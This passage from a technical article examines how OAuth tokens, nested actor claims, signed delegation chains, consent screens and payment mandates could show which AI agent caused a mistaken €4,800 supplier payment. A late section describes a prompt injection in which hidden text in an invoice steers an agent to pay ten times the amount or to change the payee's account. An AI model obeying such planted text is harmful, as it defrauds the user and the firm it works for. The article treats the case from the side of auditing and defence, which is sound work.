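That proposal is McGuinness's *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens* (2026). A running copy receives a signed statement of its identity, which it presents to the authorization server as the actor token. The client ID keeps its old meaning, and the draft allows actor tokens in some requests other than token exchange. In a blog post, *Client instances are actors not new clients*, McGuinness argues that an investigator needs to know which copy acted, with which key and on whose authority, and that a client ID alone doesn't show this. A related draft, *oauth-ai-agent-instance* (2026), distinguishes the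 agent platform, which holds the registration, from the agent instance, which it defines as a specific session, task execution or runtime.

For the €4,800 payment, an instance identifier would let the firm find the one session, out of perhaps forty that morning, in which the amount changed. But the identifier is only useful if the firm kept a record of that session, because that copy of the agent may have shut down seconds after paying.

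A service may need less detail than the firm. Flanagan writes that a service learns "remarkably little" about whether to allow a request from knowing which software is calling, and it may be able to confirm an agent's authority without learning who its user is. She also worries that services could use such identifiers to link a person's activities. That could happen even if an authorization server gives Alice a different `sub` at each service. If Alice's personal assistant had one permanent name, two services could compare actor claims and find that they share a customer. A new identifier for each task would make this harder while still letting the firm find the right session.

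### When the agent is the subject

When an agent obtains a token with its own credentials, `sub` names the agent instead of Alice. Auth0, which provides login systems for other companies' applications, documents both arrangements. When a user is present, `sub` names the user and `act` names the agent. When an agent uses the client credentials grant, `sub` names the agent and the token doesn't name a user.

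This is accurate for an agent that works on its own behalf, but an auditor can misread the result in two ways. First, the auditor may mistake the subject for a person. Many logs copy `sub` into a column headed "user", and an Auth0 customer can choose the identifier that appears there. If a firm called its agent `alice-assistant`, the agent's log entries would look at first like Alice's. Second, the auditor may search for the agent only in the "actor" column, find nothing, and conclude that it made no payments.

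The type claims would prevent both mistakes, since they would label the subject `ai_agent`. In Auth0's system, though, each receiving service has to opt in before its tokens include these claims. Auth0 advises customers to review how their services read `sub` before opting in, because some may not expect an agent there.

A token with the agent as subject may also omit a user who was involved in the task, as in the log entry with `user=svc-payment-agent`. As Auth0's documentation says, no user takes part in this kind of login, but one may still be involved in the task.

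### Between organisations

So far the bank's server has issued every token. In practice Alice probably logs in to her firm's own identity provider, the system that handles logins for all its applications, and the bank would have to rely on what that system tells it. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) is a proposed way to do this, also known as Cross App Access. It involves two exchanges at two organisations, which Zuplo's *Cross App Access (XAA)* describes as follows:

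1. Alice logs in at the firm, and the assistant receives an ID token, a signed statement that she did so. The assistant sends it to the firm's identity provider in a token exchange and asks for an ID-JAG addressed to the bank's authorization server. The provider checks the firm's policies and returns one, valid for a short time.
2. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the bank's authorization server, which checks it and issues an access token for the payment service.

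The bank still issues the token its own service accepts, while the firm decides which of its programs may request one. According to Zuplo, without this arrangement applications connect directly to each other in ways the identity provider cannot see, so when an employee leaves, the firm has to find and remove her access service by service. With ID-JAG, the firm could have stopped new tokens for the rent payments when Alice left, though a token the bank had already issued could still have worked until it expired.

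Stytch's *Cross App Access (XAA) Flow* shows what a receiving server may check. Stytch, another provider of login systems, confirms that the ID-JAG comes from an identity provider its customer has configured and has a valid signature and the correct audience. The `client_id` in the ID-JAG must match the program making the request. Stytch then looks up `sub` among the organisation's members, first by earlier logins and then by an identifier the customer has set. If the customer attached the wrong identifier to a member, the access token would name the wrong person, even though every signature was valid.

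The ID-JAG names Alice in `sub` and the requesting program in `client_id`. The base draft lets a program send an actor token to the identity provider, but McGuinness notes that it leaves the checking of delegations, and any resulting actor claims, to later profiles. His Actor Profile is one of these. Without such a profile, the route between organisations relies on the client ID and has its weaknesses. Zuplo's gateway performs both exchanges for the agents behind it, and Zuplo's documentation describes the gateway as the requesting application. By Stytch's rule, the client ID would then be the gateway's, so the bank would see Alice and the gateway but not the assistant.

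Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell published version 04 of *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* on 21 May 2026. The OAuth working group has adopted the document, so it is further along than the Actor Profile. Both are still drafts, not standards, but companies have built products on the Authorization Grant.

### What products put in the token

A product's documentation can use the phrase "on behalf of" even when the token doesn't name the agent. Cloudflare's *Linked App Token* describes how one application can call another "on behalf of a user", for instance when a server that provides tools to AI agents calls a company's internal systems. In the simplest version, the first application receives a token when the user logs in and forwards it to the second, which checks that Cloudflare issued the token for the first application. The first application adds no information about itself or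 an agent, so an auditor could at most work out which application the token was for.

Auth0's on-behalf-of exchange does name the agent. After a user logs in through a browser application, the agent exchanges the user's token for a new one that identifies the agent in `act`. Auth0 issues no refresh tokens for this exchange, which avoids one of the revocation problems above. The new token also has a nested entry for the application the user logged in through, which an auditor who didn't know this could mistake for a second agent.

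Auth0 bases its actor claims on registration, so once a customer has linked an agent to a client, the tokens issued to that client identify the agent, even those from an ordinary user login. If an application contained both an agent and buttons for Alice to press herself, its tokens would name the agent whether Alice or the agent had acted. The claim would show that Alice used software with an agent in it, but not whether the agent chose the amount.

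Other companies promise tokens that name both the user and the agent, but don't specify which claims hold the names. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) reports that Envoy, a product for websites that want to accept customers' personal agents, keeps customer and agent distinct "in every token and log entry". Envoy supports the Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta and the software company Sierra published as draft 0.1 in October 2026, shortly after Amazon blocked Muse. The protocol lets a website verify an agent's identity and give the agent a session tied to its cryptographic key. A site that adopted the protocol would have better evidence of the agent's identity than the line of text that Amazon asks for.

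According to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance*, the gateway software vendor Traefik Labs similarly says that an ID-JAG assertion names both the person and the agent, so a firm can give the agent fewer permissions than the person has. The base draft supports this if the client ID counts as the agent's name, but the ID may not identify a single agent when a gateway serves many.

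| Product | Where the user appears | Where the agent appears | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auth0 | `sub`, or nowhere if the agent uses its own credentials | `act`, or `sub` if the agent uses its own credentials | Auth0's documentation |
| Cloudflare Linked App Token | In the user's own token, which the application forwards | No entry of its own | Cloudflare's documentation |
| Stytch Cross App Access | `sub` of the ID-JAG | `client_id` of the ID-JAG, if the agent is the requesting program | Stytch's documentation |
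| Descope Envoy | In the token, claim unspecified | In the token, claim unspecified | Vendor's announcement in Help Net Security |
| Traefik Hub | In the ID-JAG, claim unspecified | In the ID-JAG, claim unspecified | Vendor's announcement in Help Net Security |

Auth0 is the only one of the five whose documentation describes an actor claim, and it has adopted the Actor Profile's type claims while the profile is still a draft. Customers enable these claims by setting `agent_subject_claims` to `auth0-v1` for a receiving service. Auth0 does not let clients linked to an agent use the JWT bearer grant, the second step of ID-JAG. The agent can therefore get a token with a proper actor claim inside one organisation, but cannot present an ID-JAG to Auth0 to get a token from another organisation.

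## Delegation through several agents

In the full example, the assistant passes Alice's task to the payment sub-agent, which calls the bank. A token with a single actor claim would name only the sub-agent. To name both agents, an authorization server puts one actor claim inside another.

Suppose the assistant has exchanged Alice's token for one that names the assistant in `act` and has the payment sub-agent as its audience. The payment service would refuse this token, so the sub-agent makes an exchange of its own. It sends the assistant's token as the subject token and its own credential as the actor token, and the server issues this:

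```
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "client_id": "svc-payment-agent",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "iat": 1791367325,
  "exp": 1791367385,
  "jti": "c93f27",
  "act": {
    "sub": "svc-payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "firm-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the current actor, the sub-agent, and the inner one names an earlier actor, the assistant. With more agents, the most deeply nested entry would be the earliest. An auditor can get the order of events by starting with the subject, Alice, and then reading the actors from the inside out, first the assistant and then the sub-agent. Reading from top to bottom would wrongly suggest that the sub-agent had called the assistant. The payment service appears in `aud` and not in the chain because it received the request and didn't pass it on.

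### Prior actors and access

Jones and colleagues call the nested entries for prior actors "informational only" and forbid a service to consider them when deciding whether to allow a request. For example, even if the bank distrusted `firm-assistant`, its payment service couldn't refuse the €4,800 payment merely because that name appears in the inner claim. The rule applies to the service that receives the token, so the authorization server could still have refused to issue it.

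The rule has no stated reason. One practical advantage is that a service needs rules only for the agents that call it, not for every agent that might have been involved earlier.

Auditors rely on the prior actors listed in the chain because the bank's copy may be the only record of the assistant outside the firm. An investigator who saw only the current actor, the sub-agent, would ask the firm for the sub-agent's records and might never ask for the assistant's.

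The rule also makes this evidence less reliable. If a server names the wrong current actor, the bank applies the wrong limits, and somebody will probably notice. A wrong prior actor doesn't change any access decision, so the error can go unnoticed until an investigator relies on the record.

### What a chain would have to prove

To conclude from a chain that Alice's task went from the assistant to the sub-agent, an investigator needs evidence that:

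- each party in the chain took part;
- each party handed the task to the next one, and didn't just happen to be running that morning;
- the handovers happened in the order shown;
- each handover had certain limits, such as one payment of up to €480.

The signature on the nested token proves that the bank's authorization server issued these claims. If the server checked the sub-agent's credentials during the exchange or tied the token to the sub-agent's key, there may also be good evidence that the sub-agent took part.

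The bank can't see anything signed by the assistant. It has only the server's assertions about the assistant's participation, the handover and the order. The server may have good evidence for them, since it received a token that it had earlier issued to the assistant, but the final token doesn't include that evidence.

The token shows only the final scope, `payments:create`, and not the limits of the earlier handover. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service therefore can't verify whether agents along the way narrowed or expanded the scope they received. A token can have a valid signature and still record a false delegation history.

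### A signed record of each handover

Liu and colleagues propose a claim called `delegation_chain`, which accompanies `act`. It is a list of records, newest first, with one record for each time an agent passes authority to another. Alice's payment would need one:

```
"delegation_chain": [
  {
    "delegator_id": "spiffe://firm.example/assistant",
    "delegatee_id": "spiffe://firm.example/payment-agent",
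    "delegation_timestamp": 1791367325,
    "scope": "payments:create",
    "delegated_policy": (a rule that allows up to EUR 480),
    "operation_summary": "Pay supplier invoice, EUR 480",
    "root_evidence_ref": "consent-5521",
    "delegator_signature": (the assistant's signature),
    "as_signature": (the authorization server's signature)
  }
]
```

The two long names are addresses that a service can use to find each agent's public key. `root_evidence_ref` points to a record of Alice's original consent.

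In this scheme the agent that gives authority away requests the new token:

1. The assistant sends the server its own token, names the sub-agent, and states the scope and any limits it wants to pass on.
2. The server may pause and ask Alice to approve, for instance if the assistant has never used this sub-agent before.
3. The server checks that the new limits are no wider than the assistant's own and that the assistant's token was valid at the time of the handover.
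4. The server signs the record and issues a token for the sub-agent that contains it.

The assistant and the server sign the same fields, so neither can later change the record without the other. In the terms of Abadi and colleagues' calculus, the assistant's signature is the certificate that a nested actor claim lacks.

The record could also help show where the extra zero came from. If the assistant signed a summary listing €480 and the bank paid €4,800, the sub-agent is the likely source. If the summary already lists €4,800, the error happened earlier, in the assistant or in what Alice typed. This assumes that the assistant sent the sub-agent the same amount it signed.

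Most of the useful fields are optional. Liu and colleagues require the server's signature but only recommend the agent's. They expect typical deployments to omit `delegated_policy` and rely on scope, in which case the record may contain no amount. The sub-agent signs nothing, so the record shows that the assistant delegated the task but not that the sub-agent accepted it.

The firm would have to give every agent its own key, and the bank would need a way to look them up. A service that can't find a trusted key has to treat the agent's signature as unverifiable. The current version also covers only linear chains, not cases where two paths lead to the same agent.

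### Declared and verified chains

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes declared chains, which the authorization server vouches for, from verified chains, which the agents also sign. Both kinds have an identifier, `acti`, that stays the same through every exchange and that plain token exchange lacks. An investigator could search the server's log for this identifier to find every token issued during Alice's payment.

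In a declared chain, the server authenticates each agent and adds it to the existing list, and must not insert, remove or reorder earlier agents. The guarantee depends on no agent colluding with its own authorization server. That assumption is fairly plausible in the example, where the firm runs the agents and the bank runs the server. If the firm ran both, an auditor would rely on the firm's own account of events.

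The start of a declared chain is also weak evidence about the user. The first agent obtains its token with its own credentials, and the server decides under its own policy whom to name as the subject. So the chain could begin with the assistant and name Alice as the subject without containing any evidence that she asked for anything.

In a verified chain, each agent signs a "step proof". It contains the chain's identifier, the subject, the list of agents up to and including the signer, the next recipient, the time, and a hash of the chain so far. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from some data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. For Alice's payment, the procedure works roughly like this:

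1. The authorization server gives the assistant a starting value, h₀.
2. The assistant signs a proof, p₁, that includes h₀ and names the sub-agent as the next recipient.
3. The server checks p₁, computes a hash h₁ from h₀ and p₁, and issues a token that contains h₁.
4. The sub-agent checks that token and signs its own proof, p₂, which includes h₁ and names the payment service as the next recipient.
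5. The server checks p₂, computes h₂ from h₁ and p₂, and issues the token for the bank.

With some details omitted, the general formula is hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, pₙ). Because p₂ contains h₁, replacing p₁ later would create a mismatch with what the sub-agent signed.

An auditor gets signed evidence that both agents took part, in this order, and that the assistant meant the sub-agent to act next. The sub-agent can also sign an optional acknowledgment that it accepted the handover, which isn't possible with `delegation_chain`. But a step proof has no field for scope or amount, so the investigator could establish that both agents handled Alice's payment and still not know which of them changed €480 to €4,800.

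Verified chains require an extra signature at each exchange, and agents and servers must encode the signed data identically. The token contains only the hash, while the proofs stay with the authorization server. An auditor therefore depends on the server to keep the proofs and hand them over.

Prasad and colleagues also change the rule about access, so that a service that sees the full chain may use it to decide whether to grant access. The bank could then refuse payments that had passed through `firm-assistant`. Both kinds of chain come in three forms, which show the service all the agents, a selection, or only the current one.

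### Agents outside the chain

The chain records how authority reached the bank, so even a verified chain can omit an agent that influenced the payment. In the model of Prasad and colleagues, an agent joins the chain only when it acts toward someone else, and receiving a token isn't enough. Suppose the assistant had asked an invoice-reading agent for the amount, and that agent had misread the invoice and answered "4,800". The invoice-reading agent would have caused the error, but it wouldn't appear in the chain because it called nobody.

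Workflows also branch. The assistant might call two payment agents, each of which gets a valid token and pays the same invoice. In the April version of their draft, Prasad and colleagues write that a valid token proves one accepted path but doesn't rule out a parallel one. To find a double payment, an investigator would have to collect every token with the same `acti` from the server's records.

Branching also complicates revocation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes VERA, a system that treats delegations as a graph and lets a firm cancel a single link. If two assistants share one payment agent, the firm can cancel one assistant's link and the payment agent can still work for the other.

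### Receipts from each authorization server

So far, one server has issued every token. Now suppose that the firm's authorization server issued the assistant's token and the bank's server issued the sub-agent's. Only the bank's server signs the final token, so the entry for the assistant is the bank's record of what the firm's token contained. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that each server sign a receipt for the agent it adds, and that the token include these receipts.

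The firm's server would sign a receipt that names Alice as the subject and the assistant as the actor, along with the time and, preferably, the identifier of the token it issued. The bank's server checks this receipt and leaves it byte-for-byte unchanged. It then signs a second receipt for the sub-agent and includes a hash of the first receipt in it. The payment service verifies each receipt with the public key of the server that signed it, and checks that the names match the nested actor claim.

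This gives an auditor direct evidence from the firm's server about the assistant. The auditor can also use the token identifier in the receipt to find the right entry in the firm's log. If the firm's server is unreachable, the auditor can still check the receipt, whereas a verified chain would require the stored proofs. McGuinness also contrasts receipts with `delegation_chain`, whose records are not linked to one another and get new signatures when a token crosses into another organisation. He is comparing his own proposal with its rivals, but the differences he describes are technical, and readers can check them in the drafts.

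The agents don't sign receipts, so the assistant's own confirmation is still missing. Receipts also don't establish earlier scopes. In an April version, McGuinness wrote that a valid set of receipts "proves only that trusted issuers attested specific visible actor hops". To allow gradual adoption, a token may include receipts for only some of its agents. These must be the most recent agents, so any gap is at the start of the chain, nearest the user.

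Each receipt makes the token longer, and the bank has to decide in advance which servers' receipts to trust. McGuinness himself says receipts add little when one server is the only trusted source, as in the original example.

### Tokens that the holder can only narrow

The proposals above involve an authorization server in every handover. It would be simpler for the assistant to add a €480 limit to a token that allows payments of up to €10,000 and pass it on, but changing an ordinary token invalidates its signature.

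Macaroons, a token format from 2014, use a chain of keyed hashes (HMACs) to let each agent add restrictions to a token without being able to remove earlier ones. The service has a secret key k and computes a first signature, s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier). To add a restriction c₁, such as "at most €480", the holder computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁), discards s₀, and passes on the token with c₁ and s₁. The sub-agent can add a restriction c₂ in the same way. It can't remove c₁, because it would need s₀, which it never received and can't compute from s₁. The service repeats the calculation from k and accepts the token if the result matches and the request satisfies every restriction.

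An auditor can see all the limits but not who added them, since anyone who held the token could have added them. Every service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key, which would also let it create one. If the bank and the firm disagreed about a payment, a macaroon would be poor evidence for the bank, because the bank could have made it.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. For chains of several agents, it uses Biscuit, an existing token format to which holders can add signed blocks. Alice's payment might produce these, with euros in place of the protocol's US cents:

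```
Block 0   signed by the firm's system
          payments allowed, budget EUR 500, at most 3 delegations
Block 1   signed by the assistant
          to the payment sub-agent, budget EUR 480, "supplier invoice"
Block 2   signed by the payment sub-agent
          task completed, with a hash of the result
```

Each delegation block names both agents and must state a purpose. Verification fails if a block allows more than the one before it, so permissions can never grow (S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂). The last block is optional and contains the sub-agent's own report, which nobody checks for accuracy by default.

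The budget offers less protection than it appears to. Prakash defines it as a ceiling for one token, not a running balance, so ten separate payments of €480 would each stay within a €480 budget. The check he describes only confirms that the declared figure isn't negative. To stop a €4,800 payment, the bank itself would have to compare the payment with the budget.

Prakash measured the protocol's overhead on a single laptop. Single-agent tokens added 0.22 milliseconds to a tool call that took 0.30 milliseconds without authentication. In ten runs where one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086%. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, though these tests didn't include a real network between organisations.

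In the security tests, the protocol rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The other two, exceeding the delegation limit and leaving the purpose field empty, break rules that the protocol itself introduced. An agent could satisfy the purpose rule by writing anything in the field. Prakash says that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, but this overlooks the nested actor claim, which can record it. He lists a comparison with a real OAuth system as future work.

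Narrowing also doesn't ensure that an agent chooses the right limit. If block 0 allowed €10,000 and the assistant misread the invoice, it could validly sign a mistaken budget of €4,800. Zhou and Zhang note that the choice of scope may depend on a model, even where cryptography prevents later agents from expanding it.

*OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Liu and Li, 2026) applies the same idea to OAuth. The authorization server issues only the first token, which it ties to the assistant's key. The assistant then signs a more limited token, tied to the sub-agent's key, without contacting the server. The service checks the whole sequence of tokens and the limits at each step, and verifies that the sender holds the last key. The authorization server would have no log entry for the handover to the sub-agent, so an auditor would need the tokens.

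None of the OAuth proposals below is a standard.

| Proposal | Who signs for a handover | Limits on record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delegation_chain` | Authorization server; the delegating agent if the deployment follows the recommendation | Scope and detailed policy, both optional | Individual draft of June 2026, due to expire on 8 December |
| Declared chain | Authorization server | Final scope only | Individual draft of June 2026, due to expire on 17 December |
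| Verified chain | Authorization server and acting agent | Final scope only | Same draft as declared chains |
| Actor receipts | The server that added the agent | Final scope only | Individual draft of July 2026, due to expire on 5 January 2027 |
| Macaroons | Any holder, without identification | Every added restriction | Published in 2014 |
| Agent Identity Protocol | Delegating agent | Scope, budget and number of delegations | Open-source code in Python and Rust, no production deployment reported in March 2026 |
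| Delegated Authorization | Delegating client | Restrictions at each step | Draft of July 2026, due to expire on 25 January 2027 |

Among the other competing proposals, *OAuth Authz Request Delegation Chain* (2026) puts a chain of signed entries into the token request, so that the authorization server can check the delegation path before it issues a token. Until services agree on a format, a firm may adopt one that its bank can't read.

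### Where the chain leaves OAuth

Many services can't accept any of these tokens. In a May message to IETF mailing lists, Sweeney (2026) gives the example of a consumer's agent that shops at Shopify stores, eBay and StockX. A site may allow access only through a session cookie, which gives it no record of any delegation.

Suppose Alice's bank worked this way, and the sub-agent used an API key, a long-lived secret string that the bank had given the firm. The token with the nested actor claim would stop at the sub-agent. The bank would log the firm's key, while the names of Alice and the assistant would appear only in records the bank doesn't have. A verified chain wouldn't help much, because the bank's log wouldn't show which chain the €4,800 payment belonged to.

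A chain of delegation can also break in the middle. If the assistant sends the sub-agent an ordinary message instead of a token, the sub-agent may obtain a new token with its own credentials. That token looks like a complete record of a task that the sub-agent carried out for itself. Some connections between agents and tools have had no credentials. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, all of which lacked authentication.

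Sweeney was responding to Mirja Kuehlewind and Henk Birkholz, who had proposed an IETF working group on auditing AI agents. He asked that the group cover chains in which some steps use cookies or API keys, and that it define a receipt tied to the content of an action, whether or not the service uses OAuth. He is building a delegation product for such sites, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome. A receipt for Alice's payment could include the amount and the supplier, and be signed before the request left the firm. The firm could then show what its agent had prepared to send, but it would still need the bank's log to show what the bank received.

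## What the user agreed to

Even a complete delegation chain leaves open whether Alice agreed to pay €4,800. Her permission, the token's scope, her instruction and her intent can all differ:

| Notion | In the example | Where an investigator might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission: what the user is allowed to do | Alice may pay up to €10,000 from the firm's account | The bank's and the firm's account settings |
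| Scope: the kinds of action the token permits | `payments:create` | The token |
| Instruction: what the user told the agent to do | Pay the supplier's invoice of €480 | The assistant's conversation history |
| Intent: what the user wanted to happen | The firm settles what it owes the supplier | Nowhere directly, so the investigator has to infer it |

A payment of €4,800 is within Alice's permission and the token's scope. If she typed 480 and an agent changed it, the payment went against both her instruction and her intent. If she typed 4,800 by mistake, the payment followed her instruction but not her intent. If the firm had already paid this invoice last week, even a €480 payment that followed her instruction would go against her intent.

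South describes a button click or a submitted form in ordinary software as a clear, auditable grant of intent. An agent may instead receive a scanned invoice with a voice command, or a long email thread with a request to deal with it, and has to work out the task and the limits of its authority. A click is better evidence of an instruction than of intent, since people sometimes type an extra zero by mistake and submit the form anyway. Still, a form has a specific field for the amount, so the agent doesn't have to work out which of three amounts in an email thread the user meant.

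### Limits that the bank can check

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension from 2023 (RFC 9396), lets a program ask for something narrower than `payments:create`. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, attributes the extension to concerns about static, coarse scopes. The program sends a list called `authorization_details`, which for Alice's invoice might be:

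```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "locations": ["https://payments.bank.example"],
    "actions": ["create"],
    "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "500.00" },
    "payee": "(the supplier's account number)"
  }
]
```

Every entry needs a `type`, which determines the other fields. The standard suggests some common fields, such as `locations` and `actions`, and leaves the rest to whoever defines the type, in this case the bank. The procedure is:

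1. The assistant sends the entry to the authorization server when it asks for a token.
2. The server rejects the request if it doesn't recognise the type or if the entry breaks the type's rules.
3. The server shows Alice the payee and the limit, and she approves them.
4. The server issues a token that carries the approved entry.
5. The payment service compares each payment with the entry. It accepts €480 and refuses €4,800.

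The protection depends on who chose the €500 limit, since an agent that misreads an invoice can also ask for the wrong limit. A limit that the firm sets in advance, or that Alice types into the bank's own page, avoids this problem. A per-payment limit doesn't catch small errors, such as paying €489 instead of €480, or a second payment of the same invoice.

A user can also state a limit in the instruction itself. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) consider a traveller who gives an agent credit card details and tells it to stay within a budget. They object that this relies on the model to behave predictably and resist attacks, so they recommend that the booking service store the card and enforce the limit.

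They also outline a way to turn permissions in ordinary language into precise access rules. Alice might say "small supplier invoices only", and software would propose a €500 limit. The software could misunderstand her, but she or the firm could read the proposed rule before any agent used it.

### A consent screen that names the agent

In a token exchange, an authorization server can name an agent that Alice has never heard of. The draft *OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users* puts the agent's name on the consent screen, the page where a user approves a program's access:

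1. The application sends Alice's browser to the authorization server, with the agent's identifier in a field called `requested_actor`.
2. Alice logs in, and the server shows her which agent wants to act for her and what it wants to do.
3. If she approves, the server returns a code tied to her, the application and the agent.
4. The application exchanges the code for an access token, and includes an actor token as evidence of the agent's identity.
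5. The server checks that this is the agent Alice approved, and issues a token with her in `sub` and the agent in `act`.

The draft began in 2025 as an individual proposal and is not a standard. Its token looks much like one from a token exchange, so the evidence of consent is mainly in the server's records. The records can show that somebody logged in as Alice approved this agent, with this scope, at a particular time. An investigator would also need the wording of the consent screen to judge what she agreed to. "Firm Assistant wants to help with your banking" is much weaker evidence than a page that mentions payments and a limit. Her approval covers only the assistant, not a sub-agent it calls later.

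### Agreements that the user signs

South and colleagues propose that the user issue the credential. They want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the necessary permissions. For Alice, this would work as follows:

1. She creates a credential that identifies the assistant and its properties, lists its permissions and the contexts in which they apply, and includes information about herself.
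2. She signs the credential with her own key.
3. The assistant presents it to the bank.
4. The bank verifies the signature and checks the payment against the permissions.

This resembles the certificate in Abadi and colleagues' calculus. An attacker who took over the authorization server could not forge Alice's signature without her key. The bank still has to know whose key it is, and South and colleagues would accept anything from an email account to a more robust digital identity. With only an email account, the signature might show only that somebody had access to Alice's mailbox. If her key is on the computer where the assistant runs, the assistant may be able to sign for her.

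The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, applies the same idea to purchases. Its signed records are called mandates. In the original version, a purchase with the user present has these steps:

1. The agent assembles a purchase, and the merchant signs the contents and the price.
2. The user reviews them on a trusted screen and signs the same details, which creates a cart mandate.
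3. The payment network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which can show that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

If the supplier had signed an invoice for €480 and Alice had signed a mandate for the same amount, a request for €4,800 would match neither. The mandate would be good evidence of the amount she approved, and the supplier couldn't easily claim to have asked for more.

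If the user will be away, she signs an intent mandate in advance. It contains conditions, such as a price limit and an expiry date, and the agent's description of what she wants, which she confirms. Despite its name, the mandate records her instruction rather than her intent. It is still useful because it shows how the agent understood her before buying anything. But she has agreed to the conditions, not to a particular purchase, so a bad purchase can satisfy the mandate.

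### Approval of each action

A bank can also ask Alice to approve every payment. When the assistant submits a payment, the bank holds it and sends the amount and payee to her phone. She approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and the bank stores the approval with the payment. The bank should take the amount and payee from the request it received, because if the assistant wrote the message, Alice could see €480 while approving a payment of €4,800.

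On the OAuth group's mailing list in May 2026, Mohamad Khalil Yossif explained to Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, one of the group's chairs, why a fresh login isn't enough. The standard RFC 9470 lets a service demand a stronger or more recent login before it accepts a request. Yossif pointed out that the resulting token can also authorize further actions "the user never saw". Under his proposal, the user's device would produce separate evidence for each action, tied to details such as the amount and recipient. He compared this to European payment rules that require authorization linked to the amount and the payee.

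Yossif runs a company in this field, and Shekh-Yusef replied that his document was not yet a specification. The technical point still holds because a new login doesn't by itself narrow the token's scope.

It can be hard to tell whether a person or an agent gave the approval. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the biometrics company iProov, argued at a 2026 conference that a password or passkey alone can't show which, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Forrest has a commercial interest in this argument, since iProov has released software that asks for proof an agent can't supply, such as a live face. But the problem he describes does arise whenever someone lets an agent use their logged-in browser. A face scan would show that Alice was there, but not that she read the amount.

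### Unread consent

None of these records shows that Alice read what she approved. In a 2012 study of Android users, Felt and colleagues found that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app, and that only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three comprehension questions about permissions. A clerk approving a firm's payments may be more careful than someone installing a phone app, but the study is still a reason not to treat a click as proof of understanding.

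A limit can help even if Alice didn't read it. If she had clicked through a screen with a €500 limit, the bank would still have refused the payment of €4,800. A prompt asking her to approve that payment would help only if she noticed the figure.

### Consent given weeks before

Suppose Alice approved the assistant on 1 September and the payment took place on 7 October. If the assistant used a refresh token to obtain a new access token that morning, the new token's `iat` would be 7 October. An investigator who treated this as the date of her consent would place it about five weeks too late.

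In five weeks, the vendor may have replaced the model, or Alice may have moved to another job in the firm. A consent record shows only that she approved the agent as it was on 1 September. A signed credential that describes the agent's properties could let the bank notice that the agent has changed, if somebody keeps the description accurate. An intent mandate can expire, which limits the problem but doesn't help with changes before the expiry date. Of these methods, only approval of each payment gives the bank evidence from 7 October.

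### An employer's consent

Alice may never have seen a consent screen, because the firm's administrator approved the assistant for all staff. South favours this kind of central management in companies because broad policies spare employees from approving every tool separately, which reduces consent fatigue. It is also reasonable for the firm to decide, since the money is its own.

However, the token still has Alice as its subject, and its claims may be identical to those in a token she approved herself. An auditor could wrongly conclude that she agreed to use the assistant. The server's record should therefore identify who consented, for whom and under which policy. A signed credential can mislead in the same way if the firm creates and keeps its employees' keys, because the firm could then sign as Alice.

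The administrator's approval shows that the firm allowed the assistant to make payments for its staff, but it is not evidence that Alice gave an instruction on 7 October. Whether she had authority to bind the firm is a legal matter. In shared channels, it may be unclear which employee's instruction the agent followed. South notes that no popular protocol supports agents that work for several people with different permissions.

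### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its user's instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it doesn't reliably distinguish between them. Someone who can add text to a document may therefore be able to influence what an agent does. This is called prompt injection, and the invoice with hidden instructions to pay ten times the amount was an example.

The consent screen and the signed credential would not reveal this, because Alice's approval and the assistant's request are both genuine. An intent mandate would stop the payment only if it broke one of the mandate's conditions. A cart mandate or a prompt from the bank would give Alice a chance to notice the wrong amount. She would be less likely to notice if the text had changed the supplier's account number and left the amount at €480.

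The €500 limit would stop a payment of €4,800 but not one of €480 to the wrong account, so the payee needs to be fixed as well. Both the limit and the payee have to come from a source the invoice can't influence. If the assistant reads the invoice before proposing them, the invoice's text can affect the rule meant to restrain the agent.

An investigator also can't distinguish prompt injection from an ordinary misreading using these records alone. That would require the invoice as the assistant received it and the assistant's own records.

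### Consent fatigue

The case for approving each action is strong for a single payment. It avoids the problem of old consent, lets Alice catch errors by either agent, and ties her agreement to an amount and a payee. But if the firm pays 60 invoices a day and the assistant needs five approvals for each, Alice would receive 300 prompts a day. At ten seconds each, they would take 50 minutes, and she might well stop reading them.

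NIST argues that when agents ask for approval too often, users learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving, which undermines the accountability that approval was meant to provide. It compares this to attacks in which someone who has stolen a password sends login notifications to the owner's phone until the owner approves one. South similarly expects users to face thousands of authorization requests and approve them by reflex. Forrest spoke of people who already have more than a hundred agents working for them.

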